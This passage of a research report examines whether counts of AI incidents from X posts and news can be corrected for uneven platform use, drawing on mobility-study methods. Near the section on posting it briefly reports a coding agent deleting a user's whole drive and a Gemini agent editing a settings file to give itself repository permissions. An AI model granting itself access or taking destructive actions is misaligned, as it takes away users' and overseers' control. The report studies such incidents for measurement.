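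Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The method works best where many people use Microsoft's software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Governments in all three countries block X, so Microsoft's estimates and data from X are weakest in the same places. Microsoft also gives some countries a regional average. Twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Guinea-Bissau, have the same rate, 10.1%, and their rates were also identical in each of the two previous periods.

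From these rates it is possible to estimate each country's share of the world's AI users:

share of AI users ≈ (country's population × its AI use) ÷ (8.3 billion × 17.8%)

A country's share of AI users is its number of AI users divided by the world total, which is the world's population multiplied by Microsoft's worldwide rate. India's share is 1.46 billion × 17.6% ÷ 1.48 billion, or about 17%. The last column of the table below divides each country's share of X accounts by its share of AI users. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

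| Country | Population | X accounts per 100 people | AI use, ages 15–64 | Share of AI users | Share of X accounts | Representation on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 124 million | 44 | 22.5% | 1.9% | 12.7% | Over (6.7) |
| United States | 350 million | 22 | 31.3% | 7.4% | 17.9% | Over (2.4) |
| Indonesia | 285 million | 7 | 14.1% | 2.7% | 4.6% | Over (1.7) |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.6 | 17.6% | 17% | 5.3% | Under (0.3) |
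| China | 1.41 billion | Near 0 | 16.4% | 16% | Near 0 | Almost absent |

(The populations are rounded. India's comes from Howe (2025), in *Social Media Statistics for India*, and Japan's follows from the number of phone connections per person in DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025).)

India and China together have about a third of the world's AI users but only around a twentieth of X's accounts. Japan has about 22 times as many X accounts per AI user as India. If AI users in both countries had incidents at the same rate, and X users in both were equally likely to post about them, an unfiltered search of X would find about 22 times as many incidents per AI user in Japan as in India.

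The estimates are rough because the formula uses the same share of people aged 15 to 64 for every population. Japan's share is below average, so its true ratio is higher than 6.7, while India's and China's ratios are slightly lower than the table suggests. The AI figures also date from early 2026 and the X figures from October. These problems are far too small to account for the gap between Japan and India.

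Indonesia's ratio is much less certain because the two sources differ on whether X is more widely used there or in the United States. By advertising reach, X's penetration in Indonesia is about a third of the American level. In the GWI data that Low reproduces, 50.4% of Indonesian internet users are on X, compared with 30.9% of American internet users. Both sources happen to give 44% for Japan, although the advertising figure is a share of the whole population and the GWI figure is a share of internet users.

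X use also varies among rich countries. Germany's rate of AI use, 31.1%, is almost identical to America's, but GWI found that only 16.1% of German internet users are on X, about half the American share. If a researcher found half as many incidents per AI user in Germany, lower X use could explain the whole difference, even if AI were no safer there.

The gap between the number of X accounts and the number of AI users is widest in the poorest regions. In Middle Africa, which includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Cameroon, X's tools show 661,000 accounts among more than 200 million people. Microsoft's AI usage rates for the region imply roughly 10 million AI users, or about 15 for every X account. The United States has slightly more X accounts than AI users.

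### What AI-use figures leave out

Microsoft's measure is an imperfect substitute for exposure to AI, the factor U in the formula for recorded incidents. Our World in Data points out that the measure covers only selected AI websites and apps, and leaves out AI features in other software, such as office programs and companies' internal systems. It also leaves out people affected by AI that they don't use themselves, such as job applicants.

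In a count of AI users, someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day. This matters a great deal for the X study because coding agents cause many of its incidents. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose from 15.1% to 17.8%. Over much the same period, the monthly number of proposed code changes involving AI agents on GitHub rose 28-fold, from 83,000 to 2.3 million. Dividing agent incidents by the number of AI users would therefore show an alarming rise in risk, even though most of it might come from people giving agents more work.

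Growth in coding also differs by country. By Microsoft's figures, uploads of code to GitHub grew by 129% in a year in Japan and by 78% worldwide. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that India has one of the world's largest groups of ChatGPT users, and that they are especially quick to adopt advanced features for coding and data analysis. OpenAI's figures cover only consumer accounts, so they probably understate use at work. We therefore can't assume that India's missing incidents are mostly trivial ones from casual users.

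### Posts in other languages

A monitor that searches in English, as the X study did, would probably miss many posts from Japan, even though Japan tops the table. A Japanese programmer might write "Claude" in Latin letters, but would probably describe the deleted files in Japanese. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the search catches 3% of Japanese posts about AI failures and 95% of American ones. Japan's ratio would drop from 6.7 to 0.2, while America's would fall from 2.4 to 2.3. Japan would go from the most over-represented country in the table to one of the most under-represented, and penetration figures would not show the change.

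Most of X's audience lives outside North America, the United Kingdom and Oceania, which have about 24% of the accounts that advertisers can reach. Many people elsewhere post in English, particularly in India and Nigeria and among software developers everywhere. They are likely to be the more educated and internationally minded users, and may use different AI tools from their neighbours.

The language models that sort the posts are probably a smaller obstacle than the search terms. In exam results collected by Microsoft, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-5 scored 2 points lower on a harder version of the exam. But a model that can answer exam questions in Japanese may still miss sarcasm or slang in a complaint. Rowe and colleagues say they did not systematically test their Reddit filter in any language except English, so its estimated precision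 of 0.70 may not hold for Portuguese or Hindi. A filter that works worse in one language will make harm look rarer among people who speak it.

Small technical choices can also exclude whole languages. Rowe and colleagues removed posts shorter than 50 words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so if the software counted words by looking for spaces, as simple programs do, it would have removed almost every post in these languages before any model processed them. This would have had little effect on the results from Reddit, where most discussion is in English, but the researchers designed their method for other platforms too.

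The remedy is straightforward and fairly cheap. Native speakers could write search terms for the ten or so most common languages on X, including the words people use when an agent breaks something, and then label a few hundred posts in each language to check the filter. Machine-translating the English list would be worse, because a frightened Turkish user wouldn't type a literal translation of "yikes".

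### Finding out where a post came from

To correct for differences between countries, researchers need to know which country each incident belongs to, but for most posts they don't. Users can attach a location, called a geotag, to a post, but historically only about 1–2% of posts have had one. At a rate of 1%, about seven of the X study's 698 incidents would have a geotag, far too few to compare countries. People who share their location may also differ from those who don't. For example, someone posting a screenshot of a company's server logs has good reason not to share theirs.

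Profiles provide more location information than geotags, but it is less reliable. Many users write a location in their profile, but some leave the box empty, name a city they left years ago or enter "the internet". In late 2025 X began to show the country where it estimates an account is based. This covers far more accounts than geotags do, though travel and software that hides a user's location can make the label wrong. The incident may also have happened in a different country from the one on the label, as when a journalist in Kenya posts about something that happened to a woman in Uganda.

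Neither of the main studies of posts tried to record location. None of the six codes in the Reddit study covers it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues asked Claude to extract the model, the company, the type of evidence and the level of harm from each post, but not the country or the language. To protect privacy, they removed usernames and user IDs before looking at the posts. Future studies could protect privacy in the same way and still record the country by reading it from each profile just before deleting the username.

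An incident's country isn't always obvious. Suppose a developer in Brazil uses an American company's agent to manage a database on a server in Ireland, and the agent deletes the records of customers in Portugal. Regulators in Brazil, Ireland and Portugal could each claim the incident. For estimating how many incidents go unposted, the relevant country is where the people who might post about the incident live, which here could be Brazil or Portugal.

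### Access to the posts

Researchers can search only the posts that a platform makes available. Twitter used to give academics free access to its archive, but X ended this in 2023. Its main plan for smaller organisations then cost $5,000 a month for up to a million posts. At that price, five months of collection on the scale of the X study would have cost $25,000. Prices may have changed since, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report what they paid. A well-funded institute in London can afford this more easily than a university in Dhaka, and the researchers who can afford the data also choose which languages to search in.

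The Reddit study's cost of $3,515 covers only the language model. The posts came from an existing collection of public Reddit pages owned by an organisation that some of the researchers work for. A regulator who wanted to repeat the study would first have to get the posts, which could cost much more than processing them with the model.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data. Researchers who pass a stricter vetting process can also request data that isn't public. This might include an account's country, which would solve much of the location problem. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

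The law covers only research into systemic risks in the EU. A team counting AI scams in Polish or Greek would therefore have a good case under it, but a team counting them in Bengali would probably have none, even though a much smaller share of people use X in Southern Asia and the posts are already harder to find.

### Whether news coverage is less skewed

News-based databases also have geographical biases, but the size of those biases is unknown. The OECD describes its monitor's sources as reputable international news outlets, but doesn't say how the articles divide between countries or languages. When the monitor's software picks three articles to describe an event, it ranks articles by each outlet's standing in its own country, so a leading Kenyan newspaper isn't automatically placed behind a minor American one. This improves the descriptions of events the monitor has already found, but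 it can't add events that no monitored outlet covered.

News has a clear advantage over posts because articles usually give an incident's location, so the OECD's models can fill in a country for most incidents from the text alone. Journalists can also write about victims who have never had a social-media account. In India, where newspapers are widely read and X reaches fewer than 2% of people, news may well be the better source for scams, deepfakes and failures in public services. The AI Incident Database has recorded incidents involving a self-driving bus in a Japanese city and manipulated media in Kosovo, and an English-language search of X might easily have missed both.

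Social-media posts are a better source than news reports for technical failures that don't interest journalists. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their X data. Most of the additional cases concern people who use AI agents and chatbots and post about them in English. Adding these cases to a news database would correct its shortage of technical failures, but would probably also increase the share of incidents from the United States and from men who work with computers. A reader who didn't know where the new records came from could conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous for these groups in particular.

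Social-media posts and news reports miss some incidents for the same reason. For example, a deepfake in Albanian will be missed in both if nobody searches in Albanian. A second source helps most when its gaps differ from the first's, but posts and news are likely to share gaps in covering people who are poor, elderly or speak a less common language.

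## How mobility studies correct for uneven platform use

Researchers who study travel and migration have dealt with uneven platform use for more than a decade. They can't observe everyone who crosses a border, so they count the people who post on Twitter, log in to Facebook or carry a phone on a particular network, and estimate how many others made the same journeys. The simplest method, inverse-penetration weighting, divides the count from each country by the share of its population that uses the platform. It has given plausible results for tourism but did badly in the most direct test, on migration to Sweden.

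### Finding trips in geotagged tweets

Hawelka, Sitko and colleagues (2013), in *Geo-located Twitter as the proxy for global mobility patterns*, used 944 million geotagged tweets that 13 million people posted in 2012. The researchers believe that they collected practically every geotagged tweet from that year. They turned them into counts of travellers in four steps:

1. They removed impossible journeys, in which a user seemed to move faster than 1,000 km an hour, and automated posts such as job advertisements. This left 95% of the tweets.
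2. They gave each user a home country, the one where the user had posted most often.
3. They counted the user as a visitor to any other country where he or she posted that year. About 1 million users, or 8%, visited at least one.
4. They added up the visitors for each pair of countries, such as Brazilians in Portugal.

The rule for choosing a home country is probably right for most people. *Towards real-time population estimates* (Martín, Li and Ge, 2020) used geotagged tweets to assign users to home counties in South Carolina, and the results matched users' stated locations more than 80% of the time. Countries should be easier to get right than counties. But the rule fails for people who share their location only when they travel. If a German geotags ten photographs in Majorca and nothing at home, the rule counts them as a resident of Spain who never travels abroad.

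The United States had more than 3.8 million of the Twitter users, some territories had none, and the share of people using Twitter rose more than proportionally with a country's income per person. The raw counts would therefore exaggerate the share of the world's travellers who come from rich countries.

### Dividing by penetration

To correct for this, Hawelka and colleagues divided the number of travellers on Twitter by the penetration in their country of origin. For travellers from country o to country d:

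estimated travellers = (users from o who posted in d) ÷ π_o

Here π_o is the penetration in country o. Suppose a country has 20 million people and 40,000 resident users, so π_o is 0.2% and each user stands for 500 people. If 600 of these users post from Spain during the year, the estimate is 600 ÷ 0.002, or 300,000 travellers to Spain.

The formula can also take this form:

estimated travellers = population of o × (users from o who posted in d ÷ all users from o)

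In the example, 1.5% of users went to Spain, so the method assumes that 1.5% of everyone else did too. But people who had a smartphone and a Twitter account in 2012 were probably richer and younger than average. If non-users were only half as likely to visit Spain, the true number would be about 150,000, and the estimate would be about twice that. If penetration were 80%, the same difference in habits would make the estimate only 11% too high.

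Low penetration also increases random error. Hawelka and colleagues excluded countries with penetration below 0.05% or fewer than 10,000 resident users. Just above the 0.05% cut-off, each traveller in the data represents almost 2,000 people. If five users from such a country visit Norway, the estimate is about 10,000 visitors, but chance could easily move it by 4,500 in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that low penetration led to overestimates and suggest this may explain their figures for Russia and Germany.

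### Comparison with tourism statistics

Hawelka and colleagues compared their estimated arrivals in each country with the World Economic Forum's tourism figures for 2011. R², the share of the variation in one set of figures that the other accounts for, was 0.69 for the number of tourist arrivals and 0.88 for tourist spending.

This is decent agreement for such a simple method, but it is weak evidence for the correction. The researchers don't report R² for the uncorrected counts, and the same four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain and France) ranked as the most visited with or without the correction. R² also doesn't measure whether the overall level is right, so it would be the same if every estimate were three times too high.

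It is also odd that the estimates of arrivals fit spending better than they fit arrivals themselves. Perhaps people with smartphones spent more on their trips, so the Twitter data best covered the tourists who spent the most.

The researchers also fitted a gravity model, which predicts travel between two countries from their populations and the distance between them. R² was 0.79 for the raw flows of Twitter users and 0.71 for the corrected flows. The drop is small and the model only approximates real travel, but this comparison gives no evidence that dividing by penetration brought the flows closer to reality.

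### Adjusting for age, income and neighbourhood

If young people both tweet more and travel more, researchers can treat each age group separately. This is post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that its mix of groups matches the population's:

estimated travellers = sum over groups of (group's population × share of the group's users who travelled)

Suppose the country in the earlier example has 5 million people under 35 and 15 million older people. Of its 40,000 Twitter users, 30,000 are under 35, and 540 of these went to Spain (1.8%). Of the 10,000 older users, 60 went (0.6%). The new estimate is 5 million × 1.8% plus 15 million × 0.6%, or 180,000, down from 300,000. The method still assumes that older people on Twitter travel as much as other older people.

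Cui, Xie and Liu (2018), in *Social media and mobility landscape*, used a similar method in Beijing. They inferred where many Weibo users lived and worked from 12 million check-ins, in which users tagged the venue they were at. These users were younger and better educated than the respondents to a citywide travel survey. The researchers therefore built an artificial population by copying some users several times and leaving others out until each small zone of the city had the same mix of ages and sexes as in the survey. Each copy kept the original user's commute.

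They then compared commuting distances with those in the survey, measuring similarity as the area where the two distributions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Similarity rose from 23% to 63%. If two distributions share a fraction m of their area, this measure equals m ÷ (2 − m), which is lower than m when they overlap only partly. The shared fraction therefore rose from 37% to 77%.

This is a big improvement, but the test was not fully independent, because the survey supplied both the target mix of people and the benchmark. The match for where people lived, for example, is perfect by construction. Commuting distance was not a target, so the improvement there is real evidence, although where people live strongly affects how far they commute. The match for workplaces was 65% both before and after the adjustment.

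The match for leisure destinations rose to only 54%. Cui and colleagues explain that retired people have more time for such trips, but few of them used Weibo, so the software had to copy the same few users repeatedly. Commuting distances in the outer districts also improved little.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a more sophisticated way to deal with small groups. It predicts the outcome for each group with a statistical model, using data from other groups when a group has little of its own, then weights the predictions by census counts. Ferres and Gauvin (2026), in *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression*, applied it to 2016 call records from one phone company in Santiago, Chile. The richest group made up 14% of the company's users but 31% of the population. The researchers measured how far people range around the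 centre of the places they visit, and MRP reduced the average by 17%, from 24.2 km to 20.2 km.

Much of this reduction probably did not come from correcting for who used the company. The richest group had the largest average range, 27.4 km, and weighting each income group's raw average by its census share raises the overall figure slightly, from 24.3 to 24.9 km. But the model averages the logarithms of the distances and then converts the result back to kilometres, which reduces the influence of a few people who travel very far. Ferres and Gauvin say that this contributed to the reduction and warn against treating all of it as a demographic correction. Differences between neighbourhoods may explain some of the rest. The study had no outside figure for how far people in Santiago travel, so we can't tell whether 20.2 km is closer to the truth than 24.2 km.

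### Whether phone owners travel like other people

Post-stratification can't remove differences between users and non-users of the same age, sex and neighbourhood. Research on mobile phones in poorer countries gives some idea of how much users and non-users differ.

The most reassuring result is from Kenya, where phone owners were richer, better educated and more often male than other people, but this bias had surprisingly little effect on estimates of mobility. Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues found this in 2013 by combining a year of phone records from nearly 15 million people with a survey of income, phone ownership and spending on calls. In *Heterogeneous Mobile Phone Ownership and Usage Patterns in Kenya* (2012), the same researchers had already studied how unevenly people owned and used phones there.

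Later researchers have interpreted this result cautiously. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread*, a study of Bangladesh, cites it in support of using phone data but adds that such data probably overestimate travel, because the people who can best afford a phone also travel the most. For some purposes this doesn't matter. If phone data exaggerate travel by the same factor everywhere, a model may overestimate how fast influenza spreads but still correctly predict which towns it will reach first.

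In Ghana, the bias from uneven phone use varied by district. Hosner and Strain-Fajth (2025), in *Bias estimates for mobile phone data (MPD)-derived mobility statistics*, used a household survey to compare phone users with non-users and found that users moved more on average. Across five measures of mobility in 177 districts, the bias ranged from −6 to +31 percentage points (Hosner, 2025). A bias of +31 points would turn a true figure of 40% into 71%. Regional averages varied much less, so a correction that looks adequate for a region may be badly wrong for a district within it.

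### The test on migration to Sweden

*Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data* (Chi, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of inverse-penetration weighting. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which gave them access to data on 3 billion Facebook users. They predicted each user's country from signals such as internet addresses and profile information, and counted a migration when someone lived mainly in one country for a year and then mainly in another for a year. They weighted the counts in several ways and compared the results with Sweden's population register, which covers essentially everyone who moves there for a long stay.

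The table gives the results in thousands of people. Each error is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and official migration from each country of origin, so an overestimate for one country doesn't cancel an underestimate for another.

| Method | Migrants to Sweden, 2019 | Error, 2019 | Error, 2020 | Error, 2021 | Error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 108 | – | – | – | – |
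| Raw count | 54 | 55.5 | 39.9 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Inverse penetration | 165 | 83.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 75.3 |
| Raking | 144 | 62.3 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 62.2 |
| One multiplier for all countries | 116 | 42.0 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 28.0 |
| Selection weights | 112 | 39.0 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 25.7 |

Dividing by the share of people who use Facebook gave larger errors than no correction in every year. In 2019 it turned an estimate that was half the official total into one 53% too high. Chi and colleagues explain that in poorer countries, wealthier people are more likely both to use Facebook and to emigrate. The method assumes that people who don't use Facebook are as likely to move to Sweden as those who do, but most of them can't afford to.

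Raking, a form of post-stratification, did no better. It adjusted for age, sex and region within each country, but the researchers had no data on users' wealth that they could compare with the population's.

Their preferred method, selection weights, multiplies the count from each country by

W = 1 ÷ (I × π + (1 − I) × r)

where I is the country's income per person as a fraction of the richest country's, and r is a constant that the researchers chose to fit official figures from New Zealand. It was 0.46 for 2019. In a very rich country I is close to 1, and the weight is close to the usual 1 ÷ π. Suppose instead that a country's income is 3% of the richest country's and 20% of its people use Facebook. Inverse-penetration weighting would multiply its migrants by 5, but the selection weight is only 2.2. If 60% of its people used Facebook, the selection weight would still be 2.2.

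For poor countries, then, the method hardly uses penetration. A single multiplier for the whole world, also based on New Zealand's figures, did almost as well, and slightly better in 2020. The improvement came from a comparison with real migration elsewhere. With the selection weights, the estimated total for 2019 was within 4% of the official figure, but the errors for individual countries of origin added up to more than a third of all migrants.

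Dividing by penetration did less badly in the rest of Europe. Across the European countries that reported figures, it reduced the error in 2020 and 2021, made almost no difference in 2019 and increased the error in 2022. The selection weights gave the smallest error in all four years.

Selection weights fail when an unusual policy changes who can migrate. New Zealand admits a quota of Samoans by lottery, so poorer Samoans have a better chance of moving there than elsewhere, and the method underestimates how many Samoans migrate there. It also underestimated migration to Sweden from Syria and Afghanistan in 2019, when many of the migrants were asylum seekers.

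### Whether tweeting distorts the picture

These corrections all deal with who is on the platform. Geotagged tweets pose a further problem because users choose where to post. *Understanding Human Mobility from Twitter* (Jurdak, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) looked for signs of this by comparing 7.8 million tweets from Australia with published patterns from phone records.

Some patterns matched well between the Twitter and phone data, such as people's tendency to return to the same place at 24-hour intervals. But Twitter users sent 45–55% of their tweets from their most-visited place, while phone users made a much smaller share of their calls from theirs. Jurdak and colleagues suggest that people prefer to tweet at home and to make calls when they are out. They also found two types of user among people who had tweeted from at least 20 places. One type had very predictable locations, which may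 reflect where they like to tweet more than where they go. The other type moved between places much less predictably, and the researchers consider their tweets a better guide to their real movements.

They conclude that tweets represent the movements of a population well and those of individuals less well. That seems reasonable for travel within Australia, but phone records are an imperfect standard because they also give a location only when someone uses the phone. The researchers suggest a comparison with people whose movements are tracked continuously. They excluded tweets from outside Australia, so their results don't show how often people post when they go abroad.

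Many trips probably leave no tweet. For *Twitter as a Source of Global Mobility Patterns for Social Good*, Dredze, García-Herranz and colleagues (2016) collected 8.6 billion geotagged tweets from January 2012 to September 2015, and the median user had posted ten. If someone spread ten tweets evenly over that period, a given week abroad would have about a 5% chance of containing one. The real chance is higher, since many people used Twitter for only part of the period and most people have more to post about on holiday than at work. But if the second reason is important, trips appear in the data partly because they are worth posting about. Missed trips lower the estimates and keen travellers raise them, so the two errors may partly cancel in the comparison with tourism statistics.

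### What the correction assumes

Dividing by penetration gives a trustworthy estimate only if five assumptions hold, and applying the method to AI incidents would require the same assumptions.

1. Researchers know how many users live in each place. Mobility studies support this assumption best. Hawelka and colleagues counted residents and travellers in the same set of tweets, so both numbers cover the same kind of user, and Chi and colleagues had Facebook's internal figures. Phone data are messier. Chile had 127 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2016, and *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling*, a study of Zambia, notes that some people own several SIM cards while others, such as young children, travel with a phone owner and have none.

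2. Users move like non-users within each group. The evidence is mostly against this. The results from Ghana and Sweden contradict it, and Kenya is the main exception. Finer groups help only if they capture the differences that matter, and wealth is often both important and missing from the data. Research that The Living Library's *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling* summarises found that wealthy users' movements include more long-distance connections.

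3. The data record a movement whether or not it is remarkable. This is plausible for Facebook, which can detect a change of country from the internet address of anyone who logs in. It is fairly plausible for phone calls, which people make for all sorts of ordinary reasons. It is doubtful for geotagged tweets, although the tourism comparison suggests that they are still good enough to rank destinations.

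4. There are enough users everywhere. Researchers have usually met this condition by leaving places out, as Hawelka and colleagues did. Even in the four-year collection that Dredze and colleagues used, the highest penetration of any European country was 4.4%, in the United Kingdom, and they warn that few people in low-income countries used Twitter. Smaller areas are harder still. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-scale Population and Mobility Estimation with Geo-tagged Tweets*, found a correlation of 0.816 between the number of Twitter users and the census population in 60 Australian cities and suburbs, but the match was worst among the suburbs of Sydney. No weight can help if there are no users at all, because zero divided by any penetration is still zero. *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare* describes a population where phone data would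 miss most of the places people travelled to, including areas with no reception.

5. There is an outside benchmark. Sweden and New Zealand have excellent ones, and without them Chi and colleagues would not have known that the simple correction failed. Official figures can also be wrong or count something else. Slovakia, for example, reports only migrants with permanent residence permits, so a correct estimate would look far too high. Most countries have no good figures at all: by the International Organization for Migration's count in 2022, only 45 governments provided data on migration. Chi and colleagues could find little high-quality data on migration into poorer countries, so they could not check whether their weights work there.

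## Whether the mobility correction works for AI incidents

Dividing by platform penetration does not work for most counts of AI incidents. A search found no studies that weight AI incident counts this way, so this conclusion comes from putting the mobility studies' assumptions into the formula for recorded incidents, and from research on posts about hurricanes and epidemics, where independent figures exist.

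People who study AI incidents know their records are uneven, but they mostly warn readers about it or correct for something else. Abraham and colleagues adjusted for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in a harm with growth in people's exposure to it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports unweighted country shares for AIAAIC, another public incident collection: 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told their investors, warns that the databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

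Most of this work uses news reports, which have no obvious platform penetration rate to divide by, because a journalist can write about a victim who uses no platform. The correction might therefore work only for counts based on posts.

### What the correction leaves in

Dividing the number of recorded incidents by penetration gives

records ÷ π = (U × h) × (s ÷ π) × q × d

The true number of incidents is U × h, so the estimate is right only if the other three terms multiply to 1. A comparison between two countries only requires the product of those terms to be the same in both.

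Mobility studies can get fairly close because Facebook can detect that someone has moved abroad even if the person never mentions it. This puts q and d near 1 and leaves s ÷ π as the only major source of error, though that was enough to spoil the estimates for Sweden. For AI incidents, q and d are probably small fractions, and there is little reason to expect them to match across countries.

Even the penetration rate, π, is harder to estimate for AI incidents. Hawelka and colleagues counted both residents and travellers from the same set of tweets. A researcher counting AI incidents on X would have to take penetration from X's advertising figures and then work out which country each post came from, which the X study did not record. The penetration figure and the incident count may also cover different people, as when a monitor searches only in English but the penetration figure includes everyone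 who posts in Japanese.

### Why the estimate can be four times too high

The biggest error in s ÷ π arises because people who use AI are likelier than others to be on the platform. Take a country of 100 million people, 5% of whom use the platform. Ten million people use AI, and 20% of those are on the platform. In one year AI systems cause 1,000 incidents, all of them to AI users, and equally often to those on the platform and off it. One in ten affected platform users posts about the incident, and the monitor catches every post. It therefore records

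1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 1 = 20 incidents

Suppose a researcher somehow knows that the posting probability is 10%, but uses penetration in place of coverage. The estimate is then

20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = 4,000 incidents

This is four times the correct figure of 1,000, which comes from dividing by the true coverage of 20%. The error factor is exactly s ÷ π, or 0.20 ÷ 0.05. AI users make up 40% of the platform's users (2 million of 5 million), compared with 10% of the whole population.

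A researcher who ignored the posting probability and divided only by 5% would get 400, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel out.

Since s can't be more than 1, the estimate can be at most twice too high in a country where half the population is on the platform. At 5% penetration there is room for a much larger error. The table adds a second country with the same population, the same number of AI users and the same risk:

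| | Low penetration | High penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration, π | 5% | 50% |
| Coverage among those affected, s | 20% | 70% |
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 70 |
| Estimate after dividing by π and q | 4,000 | 1,400 |

In the raw records, the second country looks 3.5 times as dangerous as the first, but after the correction the first looks almost three times as dangerous as the second. Both rankings are false, and the country with the least data now looks the most dangerous. The estimates of migration to Sweden from poorer countries went wrong in the same way.

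The correction does better when penetration differs greatly between countries. X's penetration is nearly thirty times as high in Japan as in India. Suppose that 60% of Japanese AI users and 6% of Indian AI users are on X, though both figures are guesses. If risk, posting and detection were the same in both countries, the raw records would make an AI user in Japan look ten times as likely to have an incident as one in India. Dividing by penetration would reduce the error but reverse its direction, making the Indian user look almost three times as likely as the Japanese one to have an incident.

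The estimate is too low for harms whose victims seldom use X. Cloned-voice scams are an example if most of the victims are older people. Children are a more extreme case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents affecting children from three public databases. Every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes the child's own account of what happened.

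Within one country, the same correction can overstate the number of deleted databases and understate the number of scams. It divides both counts by the same number, so if the records contain twenty deleted databases for every scam, the corrected figures will too. A regulator deciding which harm to work on probably cares more about that ratio than about the total.

Part of this is easy to fix with a survey that asks the same people whether they use AI and whether they use X. The survey would supply the 20% in the example and remove most of the error for incidents that happen to AI users. It would not help estimate the posting probability, which is the harder problem.

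### Posting depends on what happened

Phone networks record routine and memorable trips alike, but an AI incident appears on X only if someone thinks it is worth posting about.

Two incidents from the X study show how much this could matter. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity misinterpreted a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. In the other, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change a code repository. Both are in the dataset, but for every user who posts about the second kind of event, there are probably many who change the setting back without posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their data lean towards behaviour dramatic enough to motivate a public report.

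Harms that build up slowly may never give people a specific event to post about. *Safe by Benchmark* gives the examples of growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, which rarely show up as a single reportable event. If people never post about a kind of incident, weighting by penetration cannot recover it, because there are no posts to weight.

The posting probability also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with the growth of AI use, identifies two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. More incidents get reported when AI gets more public attention, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper guesses that the second effect is much stronger but doesn't measure either, and the answer could be different for posts. Richards and colleagues note that incident data in general tend to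 reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence.

Differences between countries in willingness to post bias the corrected figures just as badly. People may post less where employers are stricter or where they are more afraid of the authorities. If 10% of affected users post in one country and 2% do in another, the corrected figures will differ fivefold even if coverage, detection and risk are identical.

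### Evidence from epidemics and hurricanes

A true count of AI incidents is hardly ever available to compare with the number of posts, though one often is for infectious diseases. In several outbreaks, that comparison showed that the number of posts followed the news rather than the number of sick people.

The clearest example is Ebola in the United States, which had four confirmed cases by the end of October 2014. *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (Towers, Afzal and colleagues, 2015) reports about 251,000 tweets that mentioned Ebola in an American sample from the six weeks to 31 October, after excluding news organisations' accounts. That is more than 60,000 tweets per patient. Almost none can have come from a patient, so the tweets measured only interest or alarm.

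The researchers then tested whether television was causing this interest. In their model, each news video "infects" some viewers with an urge to tweet or search, and they lose interest once they have done so. The model accounted for 65–76% of the daily variation in tweets and searches. When they reversed it, so that tweets prompted news videos, it accounted for only 38% of the variation in news. This doesn't quite prove that television caused the tweets, because the same events could have prompted both. A test of whether one day's videos helped to predict the next day's tweets was not significant (p = 0.11), although it would miss an effect that happened within a day. In either case, the tweets did not measure illness, so the distinction hardly matters for counting cases.

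Dutch tweets about Ebola in the same year didn't follow the epidemic in West Africa either. *Too Far to Care?* covers 185,253 tweets from late March to the end of October, fewer than 5% of them from the first four months. Tweets peaked when the disease crossed the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, and neither new infections nor new deaths helped predict the number of tweets. At the end of October, total cases and deaths were growing very fast while the number of tweets was falling.

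This is perhaps unsurprising, because these tweeters were a long way from the disease. Measles in the Netherlands in 2013 is a fairer test, because the outbreak was local and eventually reached 2,640 reported cases. *Disease Detection or Public Opinion Reflection?* (Mollema, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared the weekly number of cases with news articles, 20,201 tweets and 5,521 other social-media messages. The posts correlated with cases, but more strongly with the news. Posts and articles peaked together when the outbreak was announced, when extra vaccinations were announced (and politicians also spoke up), and after an unvaccinated teenager died.

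The outbreak was mainly among Orthodox Protestants, many of whom refuse vaccination. The most common opinion in the posts was frustration with people who refuse vaccination for religious reasons, which suggests that much of the discussion came from outside the affected community. AI incidents may well produce the same pattern. Programmers with large followings might discuss a welfare algorithm's mistakes at length while the families who lost their benefits post nothing.

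A fourth study, *Identifying Influential Factors in the Discussion Dynamics of Emerging Health Issues*, found no significant correlation between Zika cases in the United States and tweets about the disease in any quarter of 2016. This is weaker evidence, because the 6 million tweets were in English but could have come from any country.

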